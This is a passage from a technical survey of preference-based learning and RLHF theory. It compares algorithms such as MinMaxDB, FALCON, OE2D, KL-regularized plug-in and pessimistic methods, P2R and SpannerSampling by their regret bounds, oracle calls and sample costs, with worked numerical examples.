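max over y of the expected value of ½[edge(y, y₁) + edge(y, y₂)],

where y₁ and y₂ are the learner's two random choices. The rival y may depend on the prompt and on the learner's probabilities, but not on the outcome of the random draw.

This definition applies even without the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If the learner shows A twice, C beats both copies and the regret is 1. Any other fixed pair has a regret of at least ½. Choosing uniformly at random brings the regret to 0, so the learner has to randomize.

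The algorithm, MinMaxDB, asks the oracle to predict the edge for every pair of responses. It then looks for a single distribution p such that every response i satisfies

(predicted edge of i over a draw from p) + 2/(γ p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.

Saha and Krishnamurthy proved that a solution always exists. Finding one is a convex problem with K unknowns, which takes time polynomial in K. The algorithm then draws both responses independently from p and passes the result of the comparison back to the oracle.

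Rearranging the condition gives p(i) ≥ 2/(5K − γ · edge of i), another form of inverse-gap weighting. A response that loses badly to p needs little probability, and no response can have an edge of 5K/γ or more.

For example, take predictions that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 80% and B beats C 73%. With γ = 100, one solution gives A 88%, B 9% and C 3%. The two draws are then the same response 78% of the time. These rounds don't need an annotator, because the edge of a response over itself is 0 by definition.

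The total regret is at most √(5KT·E), where E again bounds the oracle's total squared error. With K = 16 responses, T = one million rounds and E = 46 (the value of log M for the 20-parameter class described earlier), the average regret is at most 0.061, so on average no rival wins more than about 53% of its comparisons with the learner's responses.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bound also avoids XPO's exponential dependence on the reward range R. The edge of the best response over one whose reward is Δ lower is tanh(Δ/2). This is concave in Δ, so the average loss of reward is at most R/tanh(R/2) times the average regret, a factor of 2.2 at R = 1 and 5.1 at R = 5. As in SE-POPO, the opponent improves along with the learner. The bound does, however, depend on K.

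Realizability is essential to this reduction. Without it, oracle-efficient algorithms for ordinary bandits estimate the regret of every policy in the class. Saha and Krishnamurthy argue that doing the same from comparisons would itself cause large regret, so an algorithm that doesn't assume realizability would need significantly new techniques.

### Why online regression is the harder demand

SquareCB and MinMaxDB use an online oracle's predictions to choose which responses to try next, so the oracle's errors affect the data it receives. The oracle must stay accurate on any sequence of data produced this way. Simchi-Levi and Xu observe that this requirement leaves part of the exploration problem to the oracle, and that efficient online algorithms exist only for particular function classes.

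The choice of oracle affects MinMaxDB's regret even for linear predictors. A specialized least-squares method gives regret of order √(dKT log(T/d)), while online gradient descent gives regret of order √K · T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

Offline regression is enough when the prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm, FALCON, fits a reward function by least squares and keeps it for a batch of rounds, called an epoch. The rule for choosing responses doesn't change within an epoch, so the prompt-response pairs are independent draws from one distribution, as an offline oracle requires.

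The next epoch uses different probabilities, so the fit also has to be accurate on responses that the previous epoch tried less often. Inverse-gap weighting gave a response with a predicted gap of g a probability of at least 1/(K + γg), so the data cover it with a ratio of at most K + γg. Estimates are therefore accurate for responses that looked good, and those that looked bad need less accuracy. Simchi-Levi and Xu proved by induction over the epochs that a good response never looks so bad that the learner tries it too rarely to estimate it well. For the induction to work, γ starts small and grows with the amount of data.

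### Twenty fits or five

On the doubling schedule, epoch m ends at round 2^m, so T rounds take log₂ T epochs, rounded up. For T = 1,000,000, log₂ T is about 19.9, so the learner makes 20 fits. It doesn't need to know T in advance.

Average regret in an epoch is proportional to 1/√(data available at its start). Epoch m therefore adds regret proportional to 2^m/√(2^(m−1)), which grows by a factor of √2 per epoch. The last few epochs account for most of the total regret, so it is still of order √T.

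If the learner knows T, epoch m can end at round 2T^(1−1/2^m). The last epoch is the first one for which this is at least T:

2T^(1−1/2^m) ≥ T, or T^(1/2^m) ≤ 2, or m ≥ log₂ log₂ T.

For a million rounds, log₂ 19.9 is 4.3, so there are five epochs. They end at rounds 2,000, 63,245, 355,655, 843,393 and 1,000,000. The schedule spreads the regret evenly. The length of an epoch divided by the square root of the data at its start is at most

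2T^(1−1/2^m) / √(2T^(1−2/2^m)) = √2 · √T,

which is the same for every m. The total regret is therefore larger than on the doubling schedule by a factor of at most about log log T.

With 60,000 comparisons, this schedule has four epochs, close to the three rounds in the language-model experiments on optimistic losses. The theory thus gives some support for updating in a few large batches, although the batches in this schedule start small and grow.

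Each call is an ordinary training run, without artificial data points or extreme labels. A more general version, FALCON+, trains only on data from the latest epoch and works with any offline method whose squared error has a known bound. Gradient descent can qualify even if it stops short of the optimum. Maximum likelihood with a guarantee in log loss also qualifies, because a bound on that error implies one on squared error.

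Regret can still be large if regression error falls slowly as data grows. Simchi-Levi and Xu apply a known error bound for neural networks to functions of d inputs with smoothness β, and obtain regret of order T^((β+2d)/(2β+2d)). With 20 inputs and β = 2, this is about 530,000 over a million rounds, more than half the maximum possible. If realizability fails slightly, so that the best function in the class is off by up to e, the regret per round grows by about e√K, which is 0.2 with 16 responses and e = 0.05.

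The theoretical choice of γ is also very cautious. For 16 responses and log M = 46, γ is only about 13 in the last of the 20 epochs. A response with a predicted gap of 0.1 would then have a 5.8% chance of being selected, compared with 6.25% under uniform choice. Anyone using the method would have to tune γ.

### Offline fits for comparisons

*Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) replaces MinMaxDB's online oracle with an offline one. For K responses, it proves a best-response regret bound of order K√T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors and the quality of the oracle. MinMaxDB's bound grows as √K, so at K = 16 the offline version needs about 16 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

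One plausible reason for the extra factor is that the learner now has to reuse old data for new pairs. If both responses in a pair had probability 1/K in the previous epoch, the pair had probability 1/K².

Saha and Schapire also cover continuous action spaces, with a regret of order √(dT), where d is the dimension. The learner solves a regularized min–max problem over distributions instead of satisfying K separate conditions. Qin and Zhang describe this as the case of linear rewards, and note that the resulting distributions, like FALCON's, have low predicted regret and give better coverage to responses that look better. These properties let FALCON refit rarely, so a doubling schedule, with about 20 fits for a million rounds, should also work for comparisons.

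### Large sets of responses

A regret that grows with √K is useless when there are more responses than the learner could ever try. Qin and Zhang's algorithm, OE2D, replaces K with a measure of how hard the responses are to cover. For each prompt it finds the distribution p that minimizes

max over λ of [r̂(λ) − r̂(p) + (1/γ) · coverage of λ by p],

where λ ranges over the distributions that the learner wants to compete with, and r̂(λ) is the average predicted reward under λ. The first two terms penalize choices that look worse than λ. The last term is large if data from p would say little about the reward of λ.

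OE2D refits on FALCON's schedules, so it makes about log T calls, or log log T if it knows T. Its regret is of order √(DT log M), where D depends on the structure:

- With K unrelated responses, D = K, and the method reduces to inverse-gap weighting.
- If rewards are linear in d features for each prompt, D = d. The coefficients may vary with the prompt.
- If the learner competes only with distributions that give no response more than 1/h times its probability under a fixed base distribution, D = 1/h. Theorists call this smoothed regret.

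If the base distribution is the reference policy, 1/h limits the coverage ratio. For log M = 46 and an average regret of 0.05, competing with every policy whose ratio is at most 100 takes 100 × 46/0.05², or about 1.8 million rounds, ignoring constants. The policies that Xu and colleagues trained with a KL penalty have ratios above 8,000 for some responses, so competing with them would take at least about 150 million rounds.

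Computing the exact coverage term requires a search over pairs of reward functions, which is generally a non-concave problem. Qin and Zhang make the problem tractable in each of the three cases by replacing the term with a simpler upper bound. They also allow the distribution of prompts to drift. If no prompt becomes more than A times as likely as under a base distribution, the regret grows by a factor of A^(3/2), or about 2.8 when A = 2.

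The theorem is for numerical rewards. Qin and Zhang list an extension to RLHF among their open problems, along with an efficient implementation for general reward classes.

### Limiting policy optimization as well

In tasks with H steps, choosing a policy also takes substantial computation, so limiting regression calls alone doesn't make an algorithm efficient. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) limits calls for both model fitting and policy optimization. Its algorithm divides each epoch into H segments, one for each step of the task. In each segment, it makes one policy-optimization call, collects data with the resulting mixture of policies, and fits a model of the environment once.

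The policy-optimization call maximizes estimated value plus

(1/η) · Σ log(probability of visiting state s and taking action a + a small constant),

summed over all states and actions. This log barrier penalizes policies that almost never visit some part of the task. With one state and no small constant, setting the derivative to zero gives p(a) = 1/(η[c − r̂(a)]), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The barrier therefore extends inverse-gap weighting to several steps.

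For a million rounds and H = 10, the known-horizon schedule has four epochs, so the algorithm makes 40 calls of each kind. The doubling schedule has 17 epochs and needs 170 calls of each kind. The best earlier method needed a similar number of fits, but its number of policy-optimization calls also grew with S²A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, S²A is 200.

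The low call count comes with a very loose regret guarantee. For finite tables, regret over T rounds is of order √T, but the theorem's constant includes 10,000(H+1)⁵S⁵A⁵. With 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, this factor is about 5 × 10^15, so the bound is trivial for at least the first 10^31 rounds. When transitions are linear in known features and there may be infinitely many states, regret is of order T^(3/4).

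The policy-optimization oracle also must do more than maximize a reward, because the log barrier depends on how often the whole mixture visits each state. Hu and colleagues say that interior-point methods can solve such problems, but they have no equivalent for language models. Hu and colleagues' results, too, are for numerical rewards.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Regression calls | Regret, up to logarithms in T | Structure |
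|---|---|---|---|---|
| SquareCB | Scores | T, online | √(KT log M) | K responses, any prompts |
| MinMaxDB | Comparisons | T, online | √(KT log M) | K responses |
| FALCON | Scores | log T or log log T, offline | √(KT log M) | K responses, independent prompts |
| Saha and Schapire | Comparisons | Offline | K√T or √(dT) | K responses or d dimensions |
| OE2D | Scores | log T or log log T, offline | √(DT log M) | Small D, independent prompts |
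| Hu and colleagues' algorithm | Scores | H log T or H log log T, offline | √T or T^(3/4) | Finite tables or linear transitions |

### Choosing from responses nobody can list

For a language model, computing inverse-gap probabilities is harder than fitting the reward function. The learner needs the response with the highest predicted reward and the gap for every other response, but there are far too many possible responses to find the best one or compute a gap for each of the others. MinMaxDB has the same problem, since it needs a predicted edge for every pair of responses.

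A developer could draw 16 candidates from the current model and apply the rule to them. This takes little compute, because under the Bradley–Terry model 16 reward scores determine all 120 predicted edges. But the regret bound then compares the learner only with the best of the 16 candidates. If the model gives an excellent response one time in a thousand, that response is among the candidates for only 1.6% of prompts, and the learner can't explore it on the others.

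Linear structure removes K from the regret bound but not from the computation, since the learner must still search all the responses for those whose features the data cover poorly. *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) uses a weaker objective, smoothed regret. It assumes only an online regression oracle and a way to sample from the action space, and achieves regret of order √(T/h) regardless of the number of actions. Zhu introduces smoothed benchmarks because competing with the single best action is intractable when a large action space has no structure. If the reference policy is the base distribution, the learner can sample from it, but competes only with policies that give each response at most 1/h times the probability that the reference policy gives it.

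## When is the plain estimate enough?

The plug-in method, which optimizes the MLE as if it were the true reward, needs no confidence set, ensemble or list of responses. Wu and colleagues proved that, for the KL-regularized objective, its total online regret grows with the logarithm of T, while most of the methods described so far have regret of order √T. They also proved that it needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons offline, instead of 1/ε². The constants in these bounds grow exponentially in 1/β, so the other reductions may still be needed when β is small.

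In each online round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and the feedback source picks the better one. The learner then fits r̂ to all the comparisons so far with one MLE call and obtains π_r̂ with one policy-optimization call. Offline, the learner makes each call once. The theorems treat the policy-optimization call as exact and assume realizability and rewards between 0 and 1.

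### Why the error enters squared

For each prompt, the loss from using π_r̂ instead of the optimal policy π_r⋆ is β KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r⋆), by the identity behind the closed-form policy. This divergence is zero when r̂ is correct, and it grows with the square of the error in r̂ when that error is small.

Suppose A and B are equally good, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and the learner overestimates B's reward by e. The loss is then about e²/(8β). With β = 1, an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.005, and halving the error to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.00125, a quarter as much. Without the KL term, the learner would always give the response with the higher estimate. If B were 0.1 worse than A, an error of 0.2 in B's favour would then give a loss of 0.1, and halving both the gap and the error would only halve the loss.

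The squared error of an MLE falls like 1/n, and so does a loss proportional to it. A loss proportional to the error itself falls more slowly, like 1/√n.

### Why the reference policy's data are enough

The other half of the argument concerns coverage. If r lies between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does its average Z(x). Every policy that could be optimal therefore satisfies

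e^(−1/β) ≤ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

Data from the reference policy cover all these policies at once, so the learner doesn't need pessimism to avoid policies outside that coverage.

The proof for offline Bradley–Terry data with both responses drawn from π_ref has three steps. Let Δ = r̂ − r⋆ be the error of the fitted reward.

1. The loss is at most (1/β) · E[(Δ(x, y) − Δ(x, y′))²], where y′ comes from π_ref and y comes from π′, the optimal policy for some reward on the straight line between r̂ and r⋆. Only differences appear because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged.
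2. Replacing π′ by π_ref raises the expectation by a factor of at most e^(1/β).
3. Both responses now come from the data distribution, on which the MLE's average squared error is of order log(M/δ)/n for a class of M reward functions.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is therefore at most

constant · (1/β) · e^(1/β) · log(M/δ)/n.

If other policies generated the data, the bound gains another factor, equal to the largest ratio of a pair's probability under π_ref to its probability under those policies. The published theorem has e^(2/β) instead of e^(1/β), but e^(1/β) is enough because y′ already comes from π_ref, so the ratio bound is needed only once.

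Online, one response in each pair comes from the current policy. Two candidate policies can differ by a factor of up to e^(2/β), and the regret bound is

constant · (1/β) · e^(2/β) · dim · log(MT/δ).

Wu and colleagues state this theorem with e^(1/β), but the derivation in their appendix gives e^(2/β). As in the bound for posterior sampling, dim is the eluder dimension, which limits how often the learner's estimate can be far off on a new pair. Ordinary regret sums these errors over T rounds, which can give √(dim · T). The regret here sums their squares, and that sum is at most dim. For linear rewards, dim grows like d log T, so the bound grows like log²T.

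The method also works for preferences that no reward function can represent. The learner then computes an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats when both are subject to the KL penalty. The offline bound is worse in this setting because it contains e^(8/β).

### The simulations

Wu and colleagues compared the plug-in method with optimism on small synthetic problems, averaging results over five runs. Each problem had six possible responses and a reward determined by a 5 × 5 matrix. With β = 1, the plug-in method had a similar regret curve to optimism at two bonus strengths, though its total regret was slightly higher by the end. The plug-in method also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3.

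At these settings, e^(1/β) is between 2.7 and 20, so the experiments support the logarithmic growth but barely test the exponential factor. The language-model experiments with χPO and DPO used β = 0.05 and β = 0.005.

### What the exponential factor costs

At β = 0.1, the offline factor e^(1/β) is about 22,000, and the online factor, its square, is about 490 million. With rewards between 0 and R, the exponent becomes R/β.

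Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary, but a two-response example shows that an online plug-in learner can't avoid some regret exponential in 1/β. Let A have reward 0 and B have reward 1, and let the reference policy give B with probability e^(−1/(2β)). At β = 0.05, this is about one time in 22,000, yet the optimal policy gives B more than 99.99% of the time. If the learner's first estimate of B's reward is 0, it keeps sampling from the reference policy and comparing A with A until B appears. With two draws per round, this takes about 11,000 rounds on average, and each round adds about 0.5 to the regularized regret. An optimistic learner would try B in the first round. Online DPO can likewise fail for a time exponential in 1/β.

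Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, replace the eluder dimension with a factor of log T. After t rounds, the past data cover every candidate policy to within a factor of e^(2/β), so the squared error is at most of order e^(2/β) log(MT/δ)/t. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives the log T. Their first theorem is for numerical rewards, and they extend it to comparisons.

Apart from logarithms, the optimistic bound for numerical rewards has dim where the plug-in bound has e^(2/β), so the plug-in bound is better when β is above 2/log(dim). That threshold is 0.67 for a dimension of 20 and 0.14 for a dimension of one million. At β = 0.1, the plug-in bound is better only if the dimension exceeds about 490 million.

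### Plug-in or pessimism offline

Pessimism can also achieve the 1/ε rate, and without the exponential factor. Zhao and colleagues introduced such an algorithm, KL-PCB, in 2025. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper analysis for finite tables with S prompts and A responses. The algorithm counts how often each response appears, subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√count from its average reward, and uses the result to reweight the reference policy.

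Let C be the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Up to logarithms, KL-PCB has a loss of order

- SAC/(βn) if n is above SAC/β²
- √(SAC/n) if n is below SAC/β².

No algorithm can do better in either range, again up to logarithmic factors. Both formulas equal β where the two ranges meet, so the fast rate applies only to errors smaller than β. Reaching error ε takes on the order of SAC/(ε · max(ε, β)) samples. At β = 0.1, the KL term reduces the number of samples by a factor of two for ε = 0.05 and a factor of ten for ε = 0.01, but does not reduce it for ε above 0.1.

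In the tabular case, log M is of order SA, so the plug-in bound has the same form with e^(1/β) in place of C. The next table gives both sample sizes at ε = 0.05 as multiples of SA, ignoring constants and logarithms. It uses C = 16, or C = e^(1/β) where that is smaller, because C can never exceed e^(1/β).

| β | e^(1/β) | Plug-in | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 300 | 300 |
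| 0.25 | 55 | 4,400 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 4.4 million | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 190 billion | 6,400 |

The pessimistic bound is at least as good as the plug-in bound for every β and n. The two match when β is close to the reward range. The gap also closes when the optimal policy moves about as far from the reference policy as β allows. If the optimal policy at β = 0.1 had a C of at least 8,000, like the policies that Xu and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, pessimism would save less than a factor of three.

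The plug-in method can also do better than its bound suggests, because the proof needs only the largest ratio that any candidate policy reaches. If the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 1/16, that ratio is at most 16, however small β is. The plug-in method therefore needs data that cover every policy it might choose by mistake, while pessimism needs data that cover only the best policy. This is why DPO could fail in the earlier four-response problem, where the data covered the safe response well but could easily miss the misleading one.

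The comparison is slightly uneven, because KL-PCB learns from numerical rewards. KL-PCB also relies on counting, which doesn't work when most responses never appear twice. With a neural network, the penalty has to come from the width of a confidence set, and finding that width requires the search that the reductions try to avoid. A developer with plenty of data and a large β loses little by skipping that search.

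With numerical rewards, optimistic online learning has two similar ranges of β. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a single prompt with K responses over T rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is of order K/β when β is above √(K/T) and √(KT) when it is below. With 16 responses and a million rounds, the rate changes at β = 0.004. The optimistic algorithm achieves both rates without an exponential factor.

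### Tasks with several steps

The exponential factor is much worse when a task has H steps, because an error at one step affects both the later value estimates and the states that the policy reaches. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse two versions of Q-learning, which updates a table of estimated future rewards one observed step at a time. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. With S now the number of states and C measuring how well the data cover the optimal policy's states and actions, the sample sizes are, up to logarithms:

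- Plug-in version: (1/β) · e^(H(H+1)/β) · H⁸SAC/ε
- Pessimistic version: (1/β) · H⁷SAC/ε

At β = 1, the exponential factor is about 400 for two steps and 6 × 10^47 for ten. The pessimistic version keeps its estimates below the true values by subtracting a penalty at each update and never letting an estimate fall, so it does not need to compare policies through their probability ratios.

Raising β to 110 would reduce the factor for ten steps to 2.7. But the best policy could then gain at most about 0.44 over the reference policy, out of a possible total reward of 10. Hao and colleagues warn that in this range the reference policy may already be accurate enough without any data. The problem doesn't arise with single responses, because the learner can treat a whole response as one action.

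Poor coverage, and not the use of a plain estimate, is what makes the factor necessary in these proofs. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. The rewards are known. The plug-in method samples every state–action pair equally often, fits the transition probabilities and computes the best KL-regularized policy. For K pairs and an effective horizon of H, it needs of order

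KH³/(ε · max(ε, β))

samples, apart from logarithms and a term of order KH. No exponential factor appears, even if the reference policy almost never takes some actions. For small enough ε, no algorithm can do better, including one that chooses its samples adaptively.

Liu's simulations used a small problem with H = 40 and four values of β. With N samples per pair, the loss fell like 1/√N at first, then like 1/N once N passed about H³/β², which is 64,000 at β = 1. For N between 100 and 30 million, the measured loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted formula. In offline RLHF, the learner has no such simulator and can't request equal numbers of judgements on every possible response.

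### Regularized value and true reward

All these fast rates are for the KL-regularized objective, whose optimal policy keeps some probability on worse responses. Ji, Zhao and colleagues note that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on this objective may not have the best possible regret in ordinary reward.

If 16 responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and one has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0, the optimal regularized policy at β = 1 gives the good response only 15% of the time. A learner with zero regularized regret therefore still loses 0.85 in expected reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good response 99.9% of the time. A large β makes the guarantee easier to obtain because it keeps every candidate policy close to the reference policy, but this also limits how much training can improve the model.

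The distinction matters little to a developer who values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, for example to keep responses fluent and varied, and who would choose the same β with unlimited data, but it matters a great deal if the penalty is only a means to higher reward. With A equally likely responses, the regularized optimum can fall short of the highest reward by up to about β log A. Keeping this loss below ε requires a β of at most about ε/log A, or 0.018 for 16 responses and ε = 0.05. The target error is then larger than β, so the fast rate doesn't apply. Liu reaches the same conclusion for several steps, where the sample size goes back to order KH³/ε² when β is that small.

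By one measure, the plug-in method learns about true reward even faster. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) evaluates only the response that r̂ ranks highest, and measures how much less true reward it earns than the best response. Offline, this expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reduce it to ε. Online, the total loss stays bounded however long training runs. The measure excludes the losses of the randomized policies that the learner still uses to collect comparisons.

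Suppose we know that the rewards of C and A differ by 1, but not which is higher. The better response wins 73% of comparisons, and the MLE picks the wrong one only if the better response loses at least half of them. This has probability at most 0.887^n, which is 0.25% after 50 comparisons and 0.0006% after 100. The MLE can therefore rank the responses correctly long before it accurately estimates the size of the difference, which determines the regularized policy's probabilities.

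Kang extends this argument to general classes by assuming that, under every candidate reward, the best response to almost every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. The six-candidate example from the start fails this condition because one candidate gives A, B and C the same reward. Prompts to language models often have many nearly equivalent answers, which makes the margin tiny or zero. The theorem's constants have no stated numerical values and may be large when β is small. To use the result, a developer would also have to search all possible texts for the highest-ranked response, as with inverse-gap weighting.

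## Is the policy-optimization step a fair thing to assume?

The plug-in guarantees treat the policy-optimization call as exact, and most of the other reductions also assume the learner can obtain the best policy for any reward function. When states and actions fit in a small table, standard algorithms do this in polynomial time. For a language model, the best policy has a simple formula, but drawing a response from it can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The number of attempts depends mainly on how well the reference policy covers the responses the best policy favours.

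### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, leave policy optimization to an existing reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm that expects numerical rewards. Their preference-to-reward interface, P2R, supplies those rewards. It starts with one fixed trajectory τ₀ from a random policy. When the RL algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory τ, P2R takes these steps:

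1. Find the largest disagreement between any two plausible reward functions about r(τ) − r(τ₀).
2. If the disagreement is below 2ε₀, return the value that any one of them gives.
3. Otherwise, have the feedback source compare τ with τ₀ m times. Convert the win rate into a reward difference and return that.
4. Discard the reward functions that fit the collected differences poorly.

These rewards are slightly wrong, so the RL algorithm must tolerate errors in them. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ε). They set ε₀ to g(ε)/2. In a small tabular problem, any algorithm tolerates errors of order ε/H, because an error of e at each of H steps changes a policy's value by at most eH.

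P2R requests feedback on only d trajectories, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward differences. It compares each one with τ₀ about dκ² log(d/δ)/ε₀² times, for a total of order d²κ²/g(ε)² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The RL algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards. It also does the exploration needed to collect suitable data for learning the rewards, whereas a developer who fit a reward model before starting RL would have to explore the environment first.

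The comparison count is less favourable in practice. For d = 20, R = 1, δ = 0.001 and g(ε) = 0.05, step 3 requires about 8 million comparisons of the same two trajectories, ignoring constants. The proof assumes the answers are independent, but a person who sees the same pair again will probably repeat the earlier answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an extension in which one annotator ranks many copies of two items.

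In small tabular problems, P2R can also need more comparisons than episodes. With S states and A actions, the bounds are H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² comparisons. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and κ² = 26, the bounds give 52 comparisons per episode. P2R saves human labour only when the reward is much simpler to learn than the rest of the task.

The algorithm's robustness to errors also matters. Wang and colleagues can convert any RL algorithm that uses C samples into one that tolerates errors of order 1/C, but with a tolerance of g(ε) = 1/C, the bound on the number of comparisons grows like C².

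P2R also keeps some of the difficult searches. Step 1 computes the width of a confidence set. For a convex class, the binary search with regression calls described earlier could do this, but it would have to run for every new trajectory. The RL algorithm may contain another difficult search. Wang and colleagues use the efficient algorithm UCBVI-BF for tabular problems, but one of their examples for general function classes is GOLF, which picks the most optimistic value function from a confidence set. The reduction shows that learning from comparisons is not much harder than learning from rewards, but it doesn't make a hard RL problem easy.

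For preferences that no reward function can represent, Wang and colleagues use a different reduction. Two copies of an RL algorithm each produce a trajectory, and the feedback source compares the two final states. The copy with the preferred state receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Each copy's rewards change as the other learns, so the algorithm must have low regret even against adversarial rewards. If its regret over K episodes is at most B√K, then 16B²/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy that no other policy beats by more than about ε. For text, comparing only final states loses no information, because the final state contains the whole response.

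### Policy optimization by gradient steps

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, replace the black box with explicit updates. Their algorithm, PG-RLHF, assumes that rewards are linear in d features of each state and action. It runs N phases, each with three parts:

- It runs the latest policy to measure which features the policies so far have covered.
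- It collects M comparisons between trajectories from past policies and trajectories from a fixed baseline policy, then fits the reward by maximum likelihood.
- It takes T natural policy-gradient steps on the fitted reward plus a bonus for poorly covered actions. For each step, it estimates the current policy's values from sampled trajectories by stochastic gradient descent.

The reward stays fixed during the T policy-optimization steps, so only the reward fit needs human comparisons. Du and colleagues argue that each value estimate needs about as many samples as the reward fit, so comparisons make up only about 1/T of all samples. The optimization error falls like 1/√T, so an error of 0.05 takes about 400 steps, ignoring other factors, and about one sample in 400 is a comparison. Du and colleagues offer this as an explanation for experiments in which human feedback covered less than 1% of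 an agent's interactions.

The number of comparisons needed is still enormous. The reward-fitting error falls only like M^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. When this term is combined with the one for exploration, each phase needs at least order d⁴/ε⁶ comparisons, which is about 10 trillion at d = 20 and ε = 0.05.

Another part of the error does not shrink with more data. Du and colleagues consider how well a linear fit on the explored states predicts values on the states that the best policy visits. If its mean squared error there is e², the final policy can lose 2e√A/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps. This term is zero for small tabular environments and those with linear structure. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, √A is about 224, so the predicted values would have to be very accurate to keep the term small.

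Du and colleagues also analyse a version with two-layer neural networks. Its bound contains an approximation error of order m^(−1/16), where m is the network's width, so halving that error takes a network 65,536 times as wide. Their work shows that gradient steps can replace the policy-optimization oracle when values are close to linear in known features, but we can conclude little from it about large networks.

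### Why exact sampling is hard for text

For single responses, the best policy for reward r is π_ref reweighted by exp(r/β). A language model generates text one token at a time, so it needs the probability of each next token under this policy. That probability depends on every way the response could continue.

Suppose the reference policy starts with token a or token b equally often. After a, one continuation in 100 has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. After b, every continuation has reward 0.5. With β = 0.1, the total weight after a is 0.01 · e^10 + 0.99, or about 221, and the weight after b is e^5, or about 148. The best policy therefore starts with token a about 60% of the time, although the average reward after a is only 0.01. To choose the first token with the right probability, a sampler has to account for the rare good continuation.

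The weak sampling oracle of Foster and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it draws responses only from π_ref. Their strong oracle draws from any linear-softmax policy π_θ, which reweights π_ref by exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β). Both oracles return the response y along with its features φ(x, y). The learner doesn't know the features of responses it hasn't drawn, so it can't search through those responses in advance.

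A language model may be unable to simulate the strong oracle, even if a developer can adjust each next-token distribution with separate parameters. Foster and colleagues prove that some of the policies π_θ cannot be expressed with linear softmax weights at the token level. Training only a final layer at each position may therefore fail to reproduce the best policy, even when the reward is exactly linear.

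### The price of poor coverage

How many draws must an algorithm make? Let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives a response and the probability that π_ref gives it. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for problems with Y possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. To find a policy within a constant error of the best, an algorithm must either request feedback on at least Y/8 responses or make at least on the order of

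min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

sampling calls. The bound applies even to algorithms that have the strong oracle.

The proof uses a single prompt with one good response, y⋆, hidden among many useless ones. The feature vector of y⋆ is a random unit vector θ⋆, and its reward is 1. Every other response has a zero feature vector and zero reward. The reference policy gives y⋆ with probability 1/C or e^(−1/(2β)), whichever is larger, and otherwise gives one particular useless response.

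A strong-oracle call with parameter θ multiplies the odds of y⋆ by exp(⟨θ, θ⋆⟩/β). Guessing θ⋆ exactly multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), which is enough to find y⋆. But two random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the chance that ⟨θ, θ⋆⟩ exceeds β is at most e^(−β²d/2). When it does not exceed β, the odds rise by a factor of at most e. The response from a wrong guess is useless and contains no information about the right direction. The learner must therefore guess a direction, try the responses one by one, or keep drawing from the reference policy until y⋆ appears.

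The strength of this result depends on the number of features, d. At β = 0.05 and d = 512, e^(β²d/2) is only 1.9, so the theorem rules out very little. At the same β and d = 8,000, both exponential terms are about 22,000, and C becomes the limiting factor if it is smaller than that.

Coverage is necessary for fast computation here, but not for learning from little feedback, as XPO's data bound shows.

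### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs little feedback and runs in time polynomial in C. It uses only the weak oracle, and the hardness theorem for exploratory training losses doesn't apply to it.

To collect informative pairs, the learner draws pairs of responses from π_ref for each new prompt. It requests rewards for the first pair whose uncertainty √(ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ) is above a threshold ν, adds that pair to its collection and moves to the next prompt. The uncertainty is defined as in DEPO, but with Σ built from the pairs kept so far. If the learner finds no such pair within a set number of draws, it moves on without requesting feedback.

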